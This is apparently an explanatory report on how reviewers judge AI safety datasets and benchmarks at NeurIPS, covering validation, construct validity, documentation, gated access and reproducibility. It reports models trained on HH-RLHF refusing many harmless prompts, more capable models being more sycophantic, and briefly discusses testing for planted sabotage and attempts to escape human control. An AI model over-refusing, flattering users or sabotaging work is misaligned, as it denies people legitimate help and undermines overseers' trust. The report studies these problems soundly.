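People can agree with every label in a preference dataset even if training on it doesn't make models safer. A benchmark can have an accurate judge but test something that hardly matters in use. Reviewers therefore ask for downstream validation, meaning evidence that training on the dataset improves a model or that the benchmark's score predicts behaviour outside the benchmark. Authors can run the training experiment themselves, but checking a benchmark's predictions requires records of how people use models, and developers hold most of these.

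### A fair test of training data

A fair test compares the new dataset with a rival of the same size, using the same base model and training recipe. Researchers should tune the settings as carefully for the rival as for their own data. The base model should preferably have had little safety training, because a model that already refuses nearly all harmful requests has little room to improve. No test prompt should appear in either dataset, but overlap is easy to miss because so many datasets in the field reuse older prompts.

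The researchers then need to measure harmful answers, refusals of harmless requests and helpfulness on ordinary tasks, because a model can improve on one while getting worse on another. Ordinary helpfulness tests may miss unnecessary refusals, since few requests to summarise a report or fix code mention subjects that can trigger them, such as weapons or drugs.

Suppose a base model answers 20% of harmful requests and refuses 2% of harmless ones. Training on the new dataset changes these rates to 5% and 12%, while training on a rival dataset changes them to 8% and 3%. A company with a general chatbot would probably choose the rival, but one worried about its model helping someone make biological weapons might not. The paper doesn't have to settle that choice, but if it reports only how often the model answers harmful requests, readers will think the new dataset is better overall.

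### What the BeaverTails experiments show

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023 Datasets and Benchmarks track) is a safety dataset with separate helpfulness and harmlessness rankings for each set of answers. It has 361,903 comparisons of each kind.

The researchers trained several models on a smaller version of the dataset, with about 30,000 question-and-answer pairs. These included a moderation model that labels a question and its answer as safe or unsafe, a reward model that predicts which answer annotators found more helpful, and a cost model that predicts which they found more harmful. On data held out from training, the reward model matched 78.1% of the annotators' choices and the cost model 74.4%. These figures show that a model can learn the labels, but they don't show that the labels are useful.

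The more relevant experiment used both models to train Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot, with Safe RLHF. This method rewards helpful answers, penalises harmful ones, and adjusts the weight of the penalty during training. GPT-4 then compared the trained chatbot's answers with those of the original. The team repeated this with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on two other sets of preferences. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each trained model won.

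| Training method | Preference data | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | BeaverTails, separate rankings | 85.6 | 82.6 |
| PPO | One combined ranking by the same annotation team | 65.1 | 68.6 |
| PPO | Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 64.9 | 66.2 |

Ji and colleagues conclude that BeaverTails is a meaningful extension of earlier work because Safe RLHF did better than PPO on Anthropic's data. But the two models differ in training algorithm as well as data. The two PPO models are much closer to a fair comparison, and their win rates differ by only 0.1 and 2.4 percentage points. If their results were independent, it would take roughly 3,000 prompts to distinguish the larger gap from noise.

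That comparison is not quite fair to BeaverTails either, since a combined ranking discards the separate labels that make the dataset new. Separate labels may well be what made Safe RLHF work. The team could have tested this by collecting separate rankings for a sample of Anthropic's answers and applying Safe RLHF to them. The table also has no column for refusals of harmless requests, although the researchers noticed that the model trained on Anthropic's data often declined to answer or gave too little detail.

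Later use of a dataset is another kind of evidence. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023), which develops a training method, used the BeaverTails reward and cost models both to relabel 10,000 examples and to score the results. This is a reasonable way to test a training method, and it shows that BeaverTails is useful for research. But it can't show whether the dataset's labels match what people consider harmful, because the experiment assumes they are correct. *Suan* (2026), on safety training, cites BeaverTails three years after its release, but a citation is even weaker evidence that a dataset works.

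### An audit of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Carr and colleagues, 2025) examines HH-RLHF, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which by then had more than 1,000 citations and had been used to train over 200 models. To create it, Anthropic had crowdworkers talk to a model and choose between two answers. In the helpful part, about 73% of the data, they asked for advice and chose the more helpful answer. In the harmless part, they tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the more harmful one. Anthropic did not define harm for them, to encourage variety.

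Chehbouni and colleagues read a random tenth of the 42,000 preferred conversations in the harmless part. They judged only 11.8% acceptable, meaning the model refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. In 44.5%, the answer was harmless because the model had failed, for example by misunderstanding the question or producing nonsense. The other 43.7% were harmful, and annotators had preferred them only because the alternative was worse. With about 4,200 conversations, the sampling error is around one percentage point. A bigger uncertainty is that only one person, an author of the paper, labelled each conversation.

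Preference data can be useful even if the preferred answers are bad, because a reward model only has to learn which of two answers is less harmful. But many training recipes, including the one in this audit, start by fine-tuning a model to imitate the preferred answers, so the model learns directly from the nonsense and harmful advice in them.

To see what models learn from the data, the researchers trained three small, older models that had not undergone extensive safety training. They trained each model separately on the helpful part alone, on the full dataset, and on a filtered version that excluded prompts containing any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They then tested the models on XSTest, which has safe and unsafe prompts, and sampled 25 answers to each prompt. The table gives the percentage of answers that counted as refusals.

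| Model | Training data | Safe prompts | Unsafe prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpful part | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 large | Full | 33.7 | 61.2 | 27.5 |
| GPT-2 large | Filtered | 23.2 | 49.2 | 26.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpful part | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 16.0 | 44.2 | 28.2 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Filtered | 17.2 | 39.3 | 22.2 |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpful part | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
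| OPT 2.7B | Full | 26.0 | 62.5 | 36.6 |
| OPT 2.7B | Filtered | 21.4 | 59.3 | 37.9 |

Training on the full dataset made all three models refuse far more unsafe prompts, but they also refused 16% to 34% of the safe ones. Some of the answers counted as refusals were probably expressions of confusion. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and the word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's answers after training on the full dataset. Often GPT-2 was apologising for not understanding the question, as many of the preferred answers did.

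The refusals also depended on who the prompt was about. The researchers inserted each of the 50 identity terms into 50 XSTest prompts about discrimination. After training on the full dataset, GPT-2 refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans but only 20% of those about older people. Terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmless part of the dataset, while "old" and "young" appeared more often in the helpful part. The model may therefore have learned to associate certain groups with harm.

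Filtering out the identity terms lowered refusals for almost all of these groups. But it also removed training examples, so the datasets compared also differ in size. On XSTest itself, the difference between refusals of unsafe and safe prompts hardly changed for GPT-2 and OPT, and shrank for Pythia. The filtered data mostly made models refuse less, without making them better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones.

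The audit also covered 100 of the most relevant papers that cite Anthropic's work. Fewer than half were about safety, and most used the dataset as a benchmark for preference optimisation or cited the work as background. Half mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, often as an unavoidable consequence of making models safer, whereas Anthropic had described it as a limitation of its own data.

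Reviewers judging the new dataset could have found the poor answers by reading a sample. Someone who reads 50 random preferred answers from the harmless part should expect about six acceptable ones, and that takes an hour or two. Reviewers could not have known how later researchers would use the dataset, and in 2022 they could not have asked for results on XSTest, which came out in 2023. Audits after publication are still needed for problems that show up only in use, and NeurIPS explicitly welcomes them in its E&D track.

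### What a benchmark score measures

The audit used XSTest to show what the training data did, so its findings depend on whether XSTest measures over-refusal properly. Every downstream test of training data depends on some benchmark in this way. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues describe several aspects of it, applied here to an imagined benchmark of harmful requests.

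| Aspect | Question for the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the requests look like requests for harmful help? |
| Content validity | Do they cover all the important kinds of harm? |
| Ecological validity | Do they resemble what people really ask, and how? |
| Predictive validity | Do models with worse scores cause more harm later? |
| Convergent validity | Do other tests of harmfulness give similar results? |
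| Discriminant validity | Does the score differ from that of tests for other properties, such as general knowledge? |

Researchers can estimate convergent validity from scores alone. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses a latent factor model for this, in which an unobserved property affects several test scores. In its simplest form, the score of model *i* on test *j* is

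*x*<sub>ij</sub> = *λ*<sub>j</sub>*θ*<sub>i</sub> + *ε*<sub>ij</sub>,

where *θ*<sub>i</sub> is the property, *λ*<sub>j</sub> is how strongly the test reflects it, and *ε*<sub>ij</sub> is error. If all scores and the property have variance 1 and the errors are independent, the correlation between tests 1 and 2 is *r*<sub>12</sub> = *λ*<sub>1</sub>*λ*<sub>2</sub>. With a third test, it follows that

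*λ*<sub>1</sub>² = *r*<sub>12</sub>*r*<sub>13</sub> / *r*<sub>23</sub>.

Suppose three refusal benchmarks have correlations of *r*<sub>12</sub> = 0.72, *r*<sub>13</sub> = 0.27 and *r*<sub>23</sub> = 0.24. Then *λ*<sub>1</sub> is 0.9, and the same calculation gives 0.8 for the second benchmark and 0.3 for the third. The third is therefore a poor measure of whatever the other two share. But if the first two use the same LLM judge, they also share its mistakes, so their errors are not independent and both will look more valid than they are.

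Bean and colleagues narrowed 46,114 papers from six conferences to 445 benchmark papers, filtering first by keyword, then with a language model and finally by hand. Twenty-nine experts coded the 445 papers. Of these, 78.2% defined the property they tested, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks, 8.1% of the total, often had this problem because people disagree about what "harmless" means. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 27.0% chose at least some of their items because they were easy to obtain.

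Just over half of the papers (53.4%) presented some evidence of construct validity. This figure is generous because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting, and this comparison is among the most useful things a reviewer could ask for.

Bean and colleagues also recommend error analysis, in which researchers read a model's failures and check that they reflect what the benchmark is meant to measure. If a model fails a test of harmful agent behaviour because it formats its answers incorrectly, the score is weak evidence about harm. Error analysis needs no new models or data, so even a small team can do it during the reply period.

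### Safety scores and general capability

A safety benchmark can agree with other safety benchmarks because they all measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Safetywashing*. The title refers to presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these scores that varied most between models. This sum, which accounted for 70.8% of the variation, became each model's capability score. Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always means safer.

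| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding US stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
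| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore tracked general capability at least as closely as a typical capability test did. A developer could improve its score on either benchmark by training a larger model, without doing any safety work.

How closely a benchmark tracks general capability can depend as much on the scoring rule as on the topic. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, and two common measures of it had correlations of 20.1% and 95.5% with accuracy on the same questions. Ren and colleagues argue that researchers therefore cannot tell in advance which benchmarks will track capability, and should measure and report the correlation. A reviewer can reasonably ask for it, since general capability scores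 already exist for most models.

A high correlation with general ability does not prove that a benchmark is invalid. If more capable models do repeat fewer misconceptions, a perfect test of truthfulness would show a high correlation too. The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of early 2024, and a range that wide tends to raise correlations. Among models of similar ability, TruthfulQA might still measure something distinct from general ability. Testing the same model before and after safety training would be a better check, because its general ability should change little.

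As Ren and colleagues point out, a low correlation proves even less, since random numbers have no correlation with capability. The estimates are also imprecise because they are based on 26 models. An approximate 95% interval is 63% to 92% for ETHICS, but about −8% to 64% for Discrim-Eval, so Discrim-Eval's true correlation could be well above 40%, the researchers' cutoff for "low". The real uncertainty is larger still because the sample includes related models from the same developers.

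The negative results are perhaps the most useful for safety. More capable models were more sycophantic, so nobody can present greater capability as progress on that benchmark, and developers have to work on sycophancy separately.

### From the benchmark to actual use

The direct way to validate a safety benchmark is to test whether models with worse scores give more harmful answers in real use. Researchers would score several models before release, draw a random sample of real conversations with each model afterwards, and have people label harmful answers by the benchmark's own definition. With eight models, the rank correlation between scores and rates of harmful answers would have to exceed about 0.74 to be statistically significant, so a modest relationship would be hard to detect. Privacy rules and developers' control of the data also make such a study harder.

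Even an accurate score doesn't show how many harmful answers a model will give in use, because that also depends on how often people make each kind of request. Suppose half of a benchmark's prompts are about fraud and half about weapons. Model A answers 19% of the fraud prompts and 1% of the weapons prompts, and Model B does the reverse, so both give harmful answers to 10% of the prompts. If a million real requests include 1,000 about fraud and 10 about weapons, Model A gives about 190 harmful answers and Model B about 12. Model B may still be more dangerous, because nearly two of its 12 harmful answers are about weapons.

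*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, the January 2026 review of 210 safety benchmarks, recommends this kind of calculation, but its counts show that most benchmarks provide little to support one.

| Feature | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, predefined test data | 186 | 89% |
| Only known risks, with predetermined triggers | 170 | 81% |
| Mainly or only pass-or-fail scores | 166 | 79% |
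| Single-turn interactions | 143 | 68% |
| Definitions or measures grounded in an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 | 38% |
| Documented blind spots | 72 | 34% |
| Levels of severity | 36 | 17% |

Only 14 of the 36 benchmarks with severity levels gave a principled reason for those levels. The review also describes how a set of prompts stands in for an abstract idea such as toxicity, and a numerical score stands in for the answers to those prompts. Halving a toxicity score therefore need not halve the harm to users.

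These counts describe how researchers designed the benchmarks, not how well the scores predict harm, and some features are defects only if the claim is too broad. A single-turn test is fine for a claim about single requests. Tests of known risks are also the easiest to validate, because somebody has already seen the harm. A reviewer should object when authors use such a test to call a model "safe" without qualification.

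There is good evidence that the AIR 2024 benchmark has content validity. Its risk categories come from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies, and the most comprehensive of three earlier benchmarks covered only 71% of the detailed categories. There is less reason to think that it resembles real use, because language models wrote most of the prompts and each test is a single exchange.

### Behaviour with no outcome to check

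Some of the behaviour that worries safety researchers most is too rare to count. If a model does something dangerous in one of every million conversations, researchers need about three million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. Other behaviour, such as a sustained attempt to escape human control, may appear only in future models. Authors cannot wait for these outcomes to validate a test that is supposed to help prevent them, so they cannot meet a reviewer's demand for predictive validity in these cases.

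Psychologists faced a similar difficulty with personality, which nobody can observe directly, and Bean and colleagues trace formal assessments of construct validity to that problem. The lack of an outcome is therefore a reason to collect other evidence, and several kinds are available:

- **Planted behaviour.** Researchers can train some models to behave dangerously under certain conditions and leave others alone, then see whether the test tells them apart. A different team should do the planting, so that the test's designers don't know what to look for.
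- **Milder behaviour.** A test for sabotage could also measure smaller and more common acts, such as hiding a mistake, whose frequency in real use researchers can count.
- **Agreement between methods.** Two tests that share neither prompts nor a judge should rank models similarly, and neither should simply reproduce the ranking by capability.
- **Coverage.** Outside experts can list the steps by which the harm would occur and check which of them the test includes.

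All of these have gaps. Planted behaviour may be easier to detect than behaviour that arises by itself, and a common minor fault may have different causes from a rare serious one. The 2026 review suggests adding safety margins, as engineers do, and treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in use. Safety margins make sense, but the failure rate is not always a lower bound, because a benchmark made up entirely of jailbreaks can have a failure rate thousands of times higher than ordinary conversations do.

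Critics can fairly object that accepting substitutes excuses weak tests, since anyone can say that their benchmark concerns a future danger and that no outcome exists yet. A convincing story about a future risk should not be enough to validate a test for it. Ren and colleagues give good reason to be suspicious of such stories. For several areas of safety research, they set out plausible arguments both for and against the area being separate from capability, and found the arguments a poor guide to the measured correlations.

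When there is no outcome to check scores against, reviewers can ask what result would have counted against the benchmark. Suppose a benchmark for hidden sabotage flags 18 of 20 models with planted sabotage and 1 of 20 without. It could have failed by flagging ten of each, so the result supports the claim that it detects sabotage of the planted kind. If the paper offers only realistic-looking scenarios and a table of scores, the lack of an outcome is no excuse, because its authors could have run the planting experiment on a small open model.

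## Documentation, code and the handling of harmful content

NeurIPS requires authors submitting a safety benchmark to describe the data in a standard format, give reviewers access to it, usually hide their identities, and often supply working code. These requirements have little to do with the benchmark's scientific value, but the chairs can reject a paper without review if it fails to meet any of them.

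### Metadata, access, code and anonymity

Each new dataset submitted to the E&D track needs a file in Croissant, an open format for describing machine learning data. The file gives the dataset's name, web address and licence, and describes its files and records in enough detail for a program to load them. Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues (2025) explain in *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks* that reviewers had lacked a reliable way to check datasets against good practice. In 2024, NeurIPS only encouraged the format, and many authors found it burdensome because the tools were new. By 2025, Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and Dataverse could generate the file automatically, so the chairs made it compulsory.

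The 2026 chairs added a second part, on responsible use, which the hosting platforms do not fill in. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, argue that it will reduce misuse, biased results and misleading conclusions. In its hosting guidelines, NeurIPS (2026) lists eight "Responsible AI" fields:

- limitations, including uses for which the data is unsuitable
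- known or suspected biases
- personal or sensitive information
- use cases, with evidence that the data captures what it is meant to represent
- social impact, including the risk of misuse and any steps against it
- whether the dataset contains synthetic data
- the older datasets it comes from
- how people or models collected, cleaned and labelled it

The use-case field is probably the hardest to fill in for safety data, because authors have to give evidence of construct validity and name the uses for which they have no such evidence. The field for older datasets may be more useful than it looks, because readers can trace a bad batch of prompts if authors name their sources. Many safety datasets reuse earlier prompts, and in 2021 NeurIPS found that continued use of withdrawn datasets was among the most common ethical problems in submissions.

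NeurIPS requires code at submission when the main contribution is something other people will run, such as a test environment or a data generator. An analysis may be submitted without code if the omission is justified. For benchmark suites, the call for papers requires code but the reviewing guidelines only "strongly" encourage it, so it is safer to assume that a safety benchmark needs it.

The table summarises which failures can end a submission before review and which ones reviewers deal with.

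| Check | Grounds for rejection without review | Left to reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Croissant file | Missing or invalid file | Cases that the first check missed |
| Responsible AI fields | Empty or placeholder text | Unclear or incomplete answers |
| Data access | Data that reviewers cannot open without asking the authors | Links that fail for a program but work by hand |
| Gated access | A gate that authors use for the wrong reasons | Whether the procedure works |
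| Code | Required code that is missing or does not run | The reasons for leaving out optional code |
| Anonymity | Authors' names in the paper, or links that identify them without a valid exception | Partial lapses that may be unavoidable |
| Ethics | None at this stage | Suggested fixes, or referral to ethics reviewers |

NeurIPS asks reviewers to let authors correct minor problems, such as a formatting error or an unclear answer, in their reply, and to report serious gaps to the area chair. Reviewers also get an automated report on whether the links work and the fields are complete. These checks can't verify an answer such as "no known biases", so somebody still has to read the answers and look at the data.

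Authors can give reviewers a private link to the data, but they must make the data public by the deadline for the final version. If they miss that deadline, NeurIPS may remove the paper from the proceedings. Authors may also keep some test items secret so that developers cannot train on them, but the public part must be the main contribution.

### Access to harmful material

Most datasets can be released openly with little risk, but a safety dataset may contain instructions for causing harm. Reviewers cannot judge the labels without reading this material, and once it is public anyone can download it. Under the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, researchers should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, but should also give outsiders what they need to scrutinise and audit the work.

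Gated access is a compromise in which people must meet certain conditions before they can download the data. NeurIPS allows it only if the gate is necessary for the public good and there is an established procedure for granting access. The procedure must be open to a large section of the public, give access quickly, and be guaranteed to last for many years. The guiding example is PhysioNet, which shares medical data with anyone who has learned how to handle data on human subjects and agrees to its rules. Authors may not use a gate simply to keep control of their data.

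These conditions suit medical records better than harmful content. Privacy training makes honest researchers more careful, which is most of what protecting medical records requires. With harmful instructions, the worry is deliberate misuse, and access controls that a large section of the public can pass will keep out casual visitors but perhaps not a determined one. Stricter controls would protect more but might break the rules. Few university teams can promise to run such controls for many years, so they will probably depend on a hosting platform.

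A gate also complicates anonymous review. Reviewers must be able to get access without revealing their names to the authors, so NeurIPS suggests that authors create a shared account and send the login details through OpenReview. A gate on a university's own site reveals where the authors work, which NeurIPS accepts as a reason to relax anonymity for a dataset. The paper must still omit the authors' names, but its links may show who they are. The NeurIPS reviewing guidelines allow no such exception for benchmarks. A gated safety benchmark with new data falls under both rules, so its authors would be wise to ask the chairs before submitting.

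The 2026 reviewing guidelines give an example from child safety, in which a dataset for testing guardrails (filters that block harmful requests or answers) does not seem to have appropriate gated access. A reviewer who knows the field's best practices well enough to help the authors fix this should explain the fix in the ordinary review. Otherwise, the paper should go to ethics reviewers. The subject alone does not justify referral. In another example, a benchmark draws on news articles with unfiltered racist and misogynistic content, but no referral is needed because the reviewer can suggest a remedy. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* similarly describe it as a misconception that every dataset on a sensitive topic needs ethics review.

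NeurIPS does not define an appropriate access gate for child safety or any other kind of harm, and its paper checklist gives authors little more help. The checklist question on safeguards covers data and models with a high risk of misuse. The accompanying advice mentions access restrictions and usage guidelines for models, and unsafe images in data scraped from the internet, but it does not specifically address harmful text that researchers wrote or generated on purpose. In its copy of the checklist, *Poly-Guard* (2025), a dataset for testing guardrails, answers "yes" and adds one sentence referring to its section on data usage, so a reviewer cannot assess the safeguards from the checklist entry alone.

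Authors can often reduce the conflict between openness and safety by releasing parts of the data under different access rules. Suppose a benchmark has 400 harmful requests and 8,000 model answers, of which 2,000 are harmful. Other researchers need the requests to run the benchmark, and a request usually contains little dangerous information. The harmful answers may contain a lot, but researchers need them only to check the scoring. The team could publish the requests, the labels and the 6,000 safe answers, and restrict access to the other 2,000 while still letting reviewers see them. Fewer people would then check the labels on the harmful answers, where a mistake by an LLM judge matters most.

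### Referral to ethics reviewers

Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS recommend changes to papers but do not decide whether to accept them. Each reviewer assesses up to five papers for the eight kinds of risk listed in NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024), which include safety and security, privacy, and discrimination. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes the process as neither disciplinary nor punitive. The programme committee rejects a paper on ethical grounds only in rare cases of gross violation, and in past cases it has invited the authors to revise and resubmit. NeurIPS does not publicly label the papers that reviewers refer.

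Whether a paper gets referred for ethics review depends heavily on who reads it. In 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees review some of the same submissions. According to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), one committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but both flagged only three of the same papers. NeurIPS has since adopted its Code of Ethics and written more specific examples, so reviewers may agree more often now.

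The best evidence on the effect of flags comes from ICLR, where they are public. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,498 flagged submissions, with the yearly count rising from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. The conference also grew quickly, and the 2026 count is still under 6% of submissions. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn, leaving about 26%, which is not far below ICLR's usual acceptance rate. A flag therefore does not seem to reduce a paper's chance of acceptance much, although flagged papers may differ from others in quality.

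The researchers then looked for later versions of the rejected and withdrawn papers and confirmed 446 resubmissions. They compared each with the original to see whether the authors had changed what the reviewer objected to.

| Change after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No visible change | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

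The changes in the last group included new safety evaluations, consent procedures and restrictions on data access. Nishi and colleagues also read 25 complete review histories. In most, only one reviewer had raised the concern, and authors often made concessions during the discussion but left them out of the resubmission.

Some of the 370 objections (83%) that led to no change in methods or procedures were probably mistaken, and in six of the 25 histories the relevant practice was already in place before the flag. The study also excludes authors who gave up a project because of a flag. Still, a dataset's authors can easily add an access gate or a warning between submissions, and new reviewers may never learn that anyone asked for one. Nishi and colleagues therefore propose that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit.

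### Compliance in 2025 and the views of authors and reviewers

The NeurIPS D&B chairs reported that in the first year of compulsory metadata, more than 80% of accepted papers used one of the four preferred hosting platforms and 13% used their own sites. Most accepted papers had the required metadata, but in the first versions 11.9% lacked licence information, 4.9% a description and 3.5% a web address. The missing licences matter most, because without one other researchers do not know whether they may train on the data. Very few authors filled in the Responsible AI fields, which were still optional, and this presumably influenced the decision to require them.

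The chairs' survey of 851 authors and 155 reviewers also covered the practical side of the new rules.

| Group | Response | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Hosting the data went smoothly | 82% |
| Authors | Had difficulties with hosting | 16% |
| Authors | Hosting and metadata rules were effective in raising standards | 63% |
| Authors | The new rules made reviews fairer or more thorough | 58% |
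| Authors | The rules had little effect on reviews | 15% |
| Reviewers | Datasets were easy to access | 77% |
| Reviewers | The automated metadata report was useful | 69% |
| Reviewers | The compliance checklist made assessment more efficient | 70% |

Authors had most trouble with very large datasets and with the platforms' traffic limits. Safety data is mostly text, so these problems should rarely affect it. About 10% of the reviewers who answered had difficulty accessing the data, and 11% judged the paper without looking at the dataset, though they had a metadata report. Such a report saves time, but it may also make it easier for reviewers to feel they have checked the data when they have not.

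### An audit of 60 datasets

Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues (2024), in *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS*, examined the documentation of 60 datasets that the D&B track published from 2021 to 2023. They used the first 30 to develop and test a scoring scheme based on the practices of librarians and archivists. Their main results come from the other 30, which they picked at random. Two people scored these datasets on 18 elements, from purpose to environmental footprint. Each element could pass or fail a minimum standard, and those that passed could also meet a standard of excellence.

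The best dataset met 86% of the minimum standards and the worst 39%. All 30 came with an explanation of their purpose and why the data suited it, and 93% passed on collection, processing and annotation. Every dataset failed on two elements, a statement of how the creators' backgrounds may have shaped the data and a measurement of the environmental impact of making it.

Neither of those two elements is a normal part of a machine learning paper, and a reader may not think that a safety dataset needs them. If they are excluded, the best dataset passed 97% of the remaining elements and the worst passed 44%. The range is therefore just as wide on the less contentious elements, even though every dataset had passed peer review.

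Documentation did not improve as NeurIPS made its requirements stricter. The median dataset met 78% of the minimum standards in 2021, 67% in 2022 and 61% in 2023. The share using a structured document, such as a datasheet with standard questions, fell from 80% to 50%. The audit covered about ten datasets a year, so the decline could be due to chance. The audit also predates compulsory Croissant files. The 2026 fields cover many of the elements that Bhardwaj and colleagues scored, but not the two that every dataset failed.

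They suggest that NeurIPS appoint separate reviewers for documentation. In later rounds an assessment took about an hour, so assessing each of the 1,995 submissions in 2025 once would take about 2,000 hours. This is modest compared with the time that several scientific reviewers spend on each paper, but few people are trained to do these assessments. Assessing only the papers likely to be accepted would take much less time.

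### Whether safety benchmarks run

None of the datasets in the audit had to come with code that an outsider had tried. For *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried the code of safety benchmarks. They looked for every benchmark paper on three topics between 30 November 2022 and 1 November 2024 and found 31: 12 on jailbreaks, 13 on hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) and 6 on prompt injection (inserted text that misleads a model). For comparison, they collected 382 other papers on the same topics.

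Two doctoral researchers, one junior and one senior, separately followed the instructions in each project's online repository of code and data. They gave up on a repository if its example script did not run after four hours of setup and repairs. The study used the better of the two results. The work took more than 220 hours.

Chu and colleagues report that only 39% of the repositories ran without modification. Their published percentages show that the 39% is a share of all 31 papers, seven of which had no code to run. The counts below are calculated from those percentages.

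| Result | Papers | Share of all 31 | Share of the 24 with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran without changes | 12 | 39% | 50% |
| Ran after changes | 9 | 29% | 38% |
| Did not run | 3 | 10% | 13% |
| No code | 7 | 23% | – |

Half of the benchmarks with code therefore worked as released, which is better than the headline figure but still poor for tools meant to let others repeat a test. The failures usually came from mismatched software versions and file paths that existed only on the authors' computers. Only 16% of the 31 papers had a flawless installation guide. Getting an example to run took about two hours on average.

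Some of this code may have worked at release and failed later, when the software it relies on changed. In six of the 27 public repositories, the code had problems with versions of the library that connects to OpenAI's models. The two testers repaired such failures in different ways. If other research groups also repair the code differently, they may publish scores from slightly different tests under the same benchmark name. Chu and colleagues did not measure how much this would change the scores.

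Only two of the 31 benchmarks (6%) included ethical considerations in their repositories. This slightly overstates the problem, because some benchmarks, such as a set of questions for detecting false statements, may need no warning. But at least 16 of the 18 benchmarks on jailbreaks and prompt injection also included no ethical considerations there. One widely cited benchmark's public repository contained 1,803 model responses, 940 of them marked as successful jailbreaks, with no warning or access control. Its paper discussed ethics, as most of the papers did, but people can download the files without reading it. Restricting access to the harmful responses would do more than adding a warning, which would not stop someone who wants the material.

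Even so, 87% of benchmark papers had public repositories, against 44% of the comparison group. Their code was also updated more often and scored slightly higher on Pylint, a program that checks Python code for errors and poor style.

The second half of the study measures how widely other researchers adopt benchmarks, using citations per day. Adoption had a correlation of 0.71 with author prominence, measured by the highest h-index on the author list. A researcher's h-index reflects how many well-cited papers they have. Benchmarks with runnable code also had significantly more citations than those with no accessible code. Pylint scores and other measures of code quality had no significant correlation with adoption, and prominent authors did not write significantly better code.

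These correlations could arise because well-known researchers attract attention whatever they publish, or because they make more useful benchmarks. The sample is also small. With 27 repositories, a correlation has to exceed about 0.38 to be significant, even before the correction Chu and colleagues made for running many tests, so they could have missed a moderate link between code quality and adoption. The results also may not extend to agent environments, preference data, or benchmarks released after November 2024.

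Chu and colleagues also compared benchmarks published at leading conferences, at other conferences, and only as preprints or workshop papers. Differences in citations were not significant (*p* = 0.072), but 31 papers are too few to rule out an effect. Pylint scores hardly differed (*p* > 0.95). Peer review had therefore not selected for tidier code or led authors to tidy it, which fits the researchers' view that reviewers do not assess repositories. However, tidiness is a weak indicator of whether code runs, and NeurIPS now asks E&D reviewers to verify that required code does. At two hours per benchmark, a reviewer with four such papers would need a full working day for this check.

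## From scores to decisions

Area chairs turn three or four reviews into a recommendation. This is harder in the D&B track, where papers are rarely "technically incorrect" and scores are higher and closer together than in the main track. According to NeurIPS, the average score in 2025 was 4.25 on a scale from 1 to 6, which leans towards acceptance, although the track had accepted only about a quarter of its submissions the year before.

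When scores are this close, small differences matter more. Suppose a track has 2,000 papers with four reviews each and accepts the top quarter. Average scores are then multiples of 0.25. If they are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, about 200 papers share the score at the cut-off. If the standard deviation is 0.5 points, about 320 do. One reviewer who changes a 4 to a 5 then moves a paper above all the others tied with it.

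The chairs therefore asked senior area chairs to rank the papers in their stacks after discussing them with the area chairs. In 2024 the senior area chairs had explained their rankings in live meetings. In 2025 they filled in a form and had to describe in detail the merits of any paper ranked below the 4.25 average. They could still use the form to argue for accepting a low-scoring preference dataset that mattered to a small field.

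These rankings only order papers within a stack, so they alone cannot show whether the twelfth paper in one stack is better than the twelfth in another. With 41 senior area chairs and 1,995 submissions, a stack held about 49 papers.

### Two committees, the same papers

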